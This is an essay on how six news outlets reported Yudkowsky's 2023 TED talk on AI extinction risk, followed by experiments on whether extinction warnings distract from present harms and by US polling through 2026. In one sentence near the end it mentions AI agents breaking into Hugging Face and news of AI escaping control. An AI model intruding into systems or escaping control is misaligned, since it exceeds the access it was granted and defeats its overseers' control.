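TED kept the recording of the talk behind a paywall in April 2023, so most people outside the room had to rely on someone else's account of what Yudkowsky had said. Six early accounts, from Axios, VOA, MediaPost, Cool Hunting, VC Cafe and Leberecht, can be checked against a transcript of the talk and of Anderson's questions.

### What the reports kept and dropped

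Five of the six reported that Yudkowsky thought AI was likely to kill everyone. Cool Hunting called his account "even more dire" but never mentioned that he was predicting extinction. It said he argued that AI could create biological and chemical weapons, manipulate governments and influence people with false information. The closest he came to this was giving Anderson the examples of persuasion and a synthetic virus. He did not mention chemical weapons or false information. Misinformation was Marcus's subject, so the writer may have mixed up the two talks.

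The quotations were less reliable than the summaries.

| Report | Words in quotation marks | Transcript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Axios and MediaPost | "I suspect we could figure" it out | "I expect we could figure it out" |
| Cool Hunting | "the gravitas we need" | "the level of seriousness that would be required" |
| Cool Hunting | "with a six-month moratorium on AI development" | "in six months, given a six-month moratorium" |
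| Leberecht | "We're all going to die" | The same claim, after "If we actually try to do this in real life" |
| VOA and MediaPost | "I think we all end up dead" | Not in the talk or in the answers to Anderson |

Most of these changes are small. "Suspect" makes Yudkowsky sound only slightly less sure that people could solve alignment with endless time and retries. The reworded line about the moratorium is more misleading. He meant that researchers were too far behind to catch up in six months, and he wanted a much longer moratorium, but a reader of Cool Hunting could conclude that he thought a moratorium was the wrong tool.

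Leberecht's shortened quotation leaves out the condition, which suggested that people could survive by not going ahead. It still represents Yudkowsky's forecast fairly, because near the end of the talk he said, without any condition, that he expected "that we all just die".

Leberecht's account has two bigger problems. He wrote that Yudkowsky was sure AI would go rogue like HAL or M3GAN, the murderous machines in two films, but Yudkowsky had told the audience not to expect the kind of attack that would make a fun movie. Leberecht also used Yudkowsky to support a case for mysticism. He argued that because AI had outgrown human understanding, asking for empirical evidence was not very useful, and priests rather than scientists now held the key. Yudkowsky agreed that people did not understand AI but drew nearly the opposite conclusion, complaining that nobody had produced an engineering plan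 he could criticise.

The line "I think we all end up dead" is not in the talk's transcript and probably comes from an interview. VOA quoted it after two other sentences that are also missing from the transcript, and did not claim that Yudkowsky had said them on stage. MediaPost then joined it to a line from the talk inside one pair of quotation marks. On stage, Yudkowsky ended his sentence about not getting to learn from our mistakes with the reason, "because everyone is already dead", which MediaPost replaced with the prediction. MediaPost also uses the word "suspect", as Axios does, and its wording of a remark by Anderson matches VOA's, including an odd choice of verb, so the writer may have relied partly on other reports.

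Axios gave the best short account of Yudkowsky's argument. It included his admission that he could not say exactly how AI would kill people, and his reason for thinking that ordinary trial and error would fail. Its one clear mistake was describing the arrival of superhuman machines as "imminent", since he had given no date.

VC Cafe summarised the argument in only one sentence, saying that superintelligent AI could probably kill us all and that we would realise too late. The first half of that sentence matches the wording of TED's description of Yudkowsky's talk, as does a phrase in MediaPost, which suggests that some of what readers learned came from TED's publicity. But VC Cafe also pointed readers to a long podcast interview with Yudkowsky, which helped curious readers more than another paragraph would have.

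None of the six mentioned that he wanted states to enforce a ban on large training runs even at the risk of armed conflict. Axios came closest by reporting that he thought AI development needed to be shut down, but it did not explain who would do this or how. Readers therefore learned how bad he thought the situation was, but not what he wanted governments to do about it. This matters because someone could find the warning plausible and still refuse to risk a war over a data centre. The omission also made him sound milder and more helpless than he had on stage.

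Lack of space is the most likely explanation, since each writer was covering a whole session or a whole week and gave Yudkowsky a few sentences. Some readers would already have known about the proposal from his article in *Time*. The reports also didn't explain why a machine with no ill will towards humans would kill them.

### Jobs, inequality and the distraction claim

Axios complained that speakers at the session had paid less attention to how AI would affect jobs, and to the possibility that it would favour the rich and powerful while harming people who were already marginalised.

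That is a fair criticism of the programme, but Yudkowsky spoke for only about six minutes of a long morning and deserves little of the blame. The programme also gave some attention to power. According to VC Cafe, Choi warned that a few technology companies controlled the most powerful models, and that the environmental impact was massive. Job losses seem to have been the larger gap, since none of the six accounts describes a talk about them.

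Critics often argue that extinction warnings in general make people care less about the harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

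In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic risk. Another group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics. Participants then rated statements about catastrophic risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

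The catastrophe headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. A ten-point version of the question in the third study gave weaker evidence of an effect, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

The results for immediate harms were mixed. In the first study, people who had read about catastrophe rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points, the opposite of a distraction effect. In the second study, those who had read about it rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is the paper's best evidence for the critics. After correction, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051).

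The third and largest study did not reproduce that result. The impact rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The P value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of roughly 0.2 points to a rise of roughly 0.4, so there could still be some distraction of this kind, but not much. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe, and as more within AI's capabilities, whichever headlines they had read.

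This counts against the simplest version of the charge, but reading five headlines is a poor substitute for watching a TED talk. Yudkowsky was visibly upset, he spoke for longer than it takes to read a few short texts, and he appeared at a prestigious event. Any of these could have made the effect larger, in either direction. By 2024 many participants, including those in the control group, must also have already seen extinction warnings, so a few more headlines may have had little further effect on their views. The Vancouver audience, however, heard Marcus and Choi on the same morning, which should have made distraction less likely there than among people who read only about catastrophe.

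Another difficulty is that someone filling in a rating scale can call every danger serious, whereas a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a research budget spent on one problem is not available for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, draws this distinction, saying that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms harder to see.

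Hoes's own conclusion was more cautious than the paper's title. In a statement from the University of Zurich, she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. It could still do so in some settings, and these experiments don't show whether a TED conference is one of them.

### Whether the talk changed minds

Two informal polls from that week give some idea of the mood. In the show of hands that Axios reported, majorities expressed both excitement and fear. The next day, Leberecht attended a private dinner about AI with roughly 150 guests. The host asked who was "only concerned" about AI, and one person raised a hand. When he asked who was "only excited", half the room did.

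Neither poll can show the effect of Yudkowsky's talk, because nobody asked the same people the same question before and after it. Axios did not report whether the show of hands came before or after he spoke, and people voting that way can see how their neighbours vote. The dinner guests had come to talk about AI and were probably keener on it than most people. Leberecht did not report how many of them had heard Yudkowsky.

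Still, the dinner suggests that the standing ovation didn't mean most of the audience was persuaded. Half of a group like this one felt only excitement a day later, which would be strange if the talk had convinced most of its audience that they were probably going to die. The clearest change of mind on record is Leberecht's own. After seeing the vote, he told the one worried guest, who was sitting next to him, that he was now "only concerned, too". He was reacting to the other guests, and perhaps half joking.

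Some TED viewers would have known the basic warning for years. In 2016 the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris gave a TED talk about the danger of building machines smarter than ourselves and losing control of them. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) summarises how he compared the danger to the way people harm ants that get in their way without hating them, and did not expect armies of malicious robots. A year later Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, had more than 17 minutes to describe how machines that are uncertain about what people want might be safer.

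TED audiences had heard before Yudkowsky's talk that a superintelligence could be a catastrophe without being malicious. His pessimism and his remedy were newer to TED. Harris had called for something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to build AI safely, and Russell had offered a research programme, while Yudkowsky asked for a ban.

TED's page for Harris (2016) showed about 6.2 million views by May 2024, and Glasp's *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* lists 3.7 million on YouTube, though the two figures may overlap. TED's page for Marcus's talk from the 2023 session showed about 1.5 million by July 2024. Harris's talk had been online for more than seven years and Marcus's for just over one, so the difference in views is weak evidence of which subject people preferred.

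None of these counts covers Yudkowsky's TED talk, so they don't show whether he reached as many people as Harris did. He also reached people through an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, which came out on 30 March 2023, almost three weeks before the conference. Glasp lists 1.8 million YouTube views for it. Some people who later watched the TED video must already have known what he thought, which makes it even harder to say what they learned from the video. A view count also includes people who stopped watching after thirty seconds and people who were already convinced.

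### Public opinion since 2023

By autumn 2026 most Americans were uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a late September poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64 per cent said that AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 per cent said too slowly. In November, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with differently worded questions and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer.

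There are too many other causes here to pick out the effect of Yudkowsky's short talk three years earlier. One was the Statement on AI Risk, which leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies signed in May 2023, soon after the talk, and which Marcus declined to sign. The one-sentence statement, which Hoes and Gilardi quote in full, set the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

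The statement gave no probability of extinction and did not call for a ban, so its signatories committed themselves to much less than Yudkowsky had. But they included people who were building the technology, which made them harder to dismiss. Much of the public also heard from them first, because TED did not release Yudkowsky's video until July. A viewer who found his warning credible that summer might have been persuaded by the talk, or might have already known that prominent scientists and executives shared some of his fear.

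Events in 2026 probably affected that autumn's polls more than the talk did. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Coxon's resignation led to television coverage of extinction risk in September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also mentioned calls for a slowdown from leaders of AI companies, and the prominence of data centres in the midterm election campaigns. Not everyone was worried mainly about extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own.

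The same poll provides a rough, non-experimental check on the distraction claim. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Months of news about AI escaping control had evidently not stopped people from caring about jobs, though they might have cared even more without it. Respondents also did not have to choose between the two priorities.

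However, concern had not necessarily led to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigns built around extinction had failed to produce lasting public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect the end of the world with their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and recommended talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. The LessWrong reader who thought newcomers needed more concrete examples than Yudkowsky gave had made a similar point. But the paper came out in November 2025, before the events that brought extinction more news coverage, so its conclusions about what such warnings can achieve may already be out of date.

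The polls are also relevant to the fear that Yudkowsky would turn people against the whole idea of AI risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Yet in the poll that Labow reported, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly. If the talk did provoke a backlash, it was too small to prevent majorities in both parties from holding this view.
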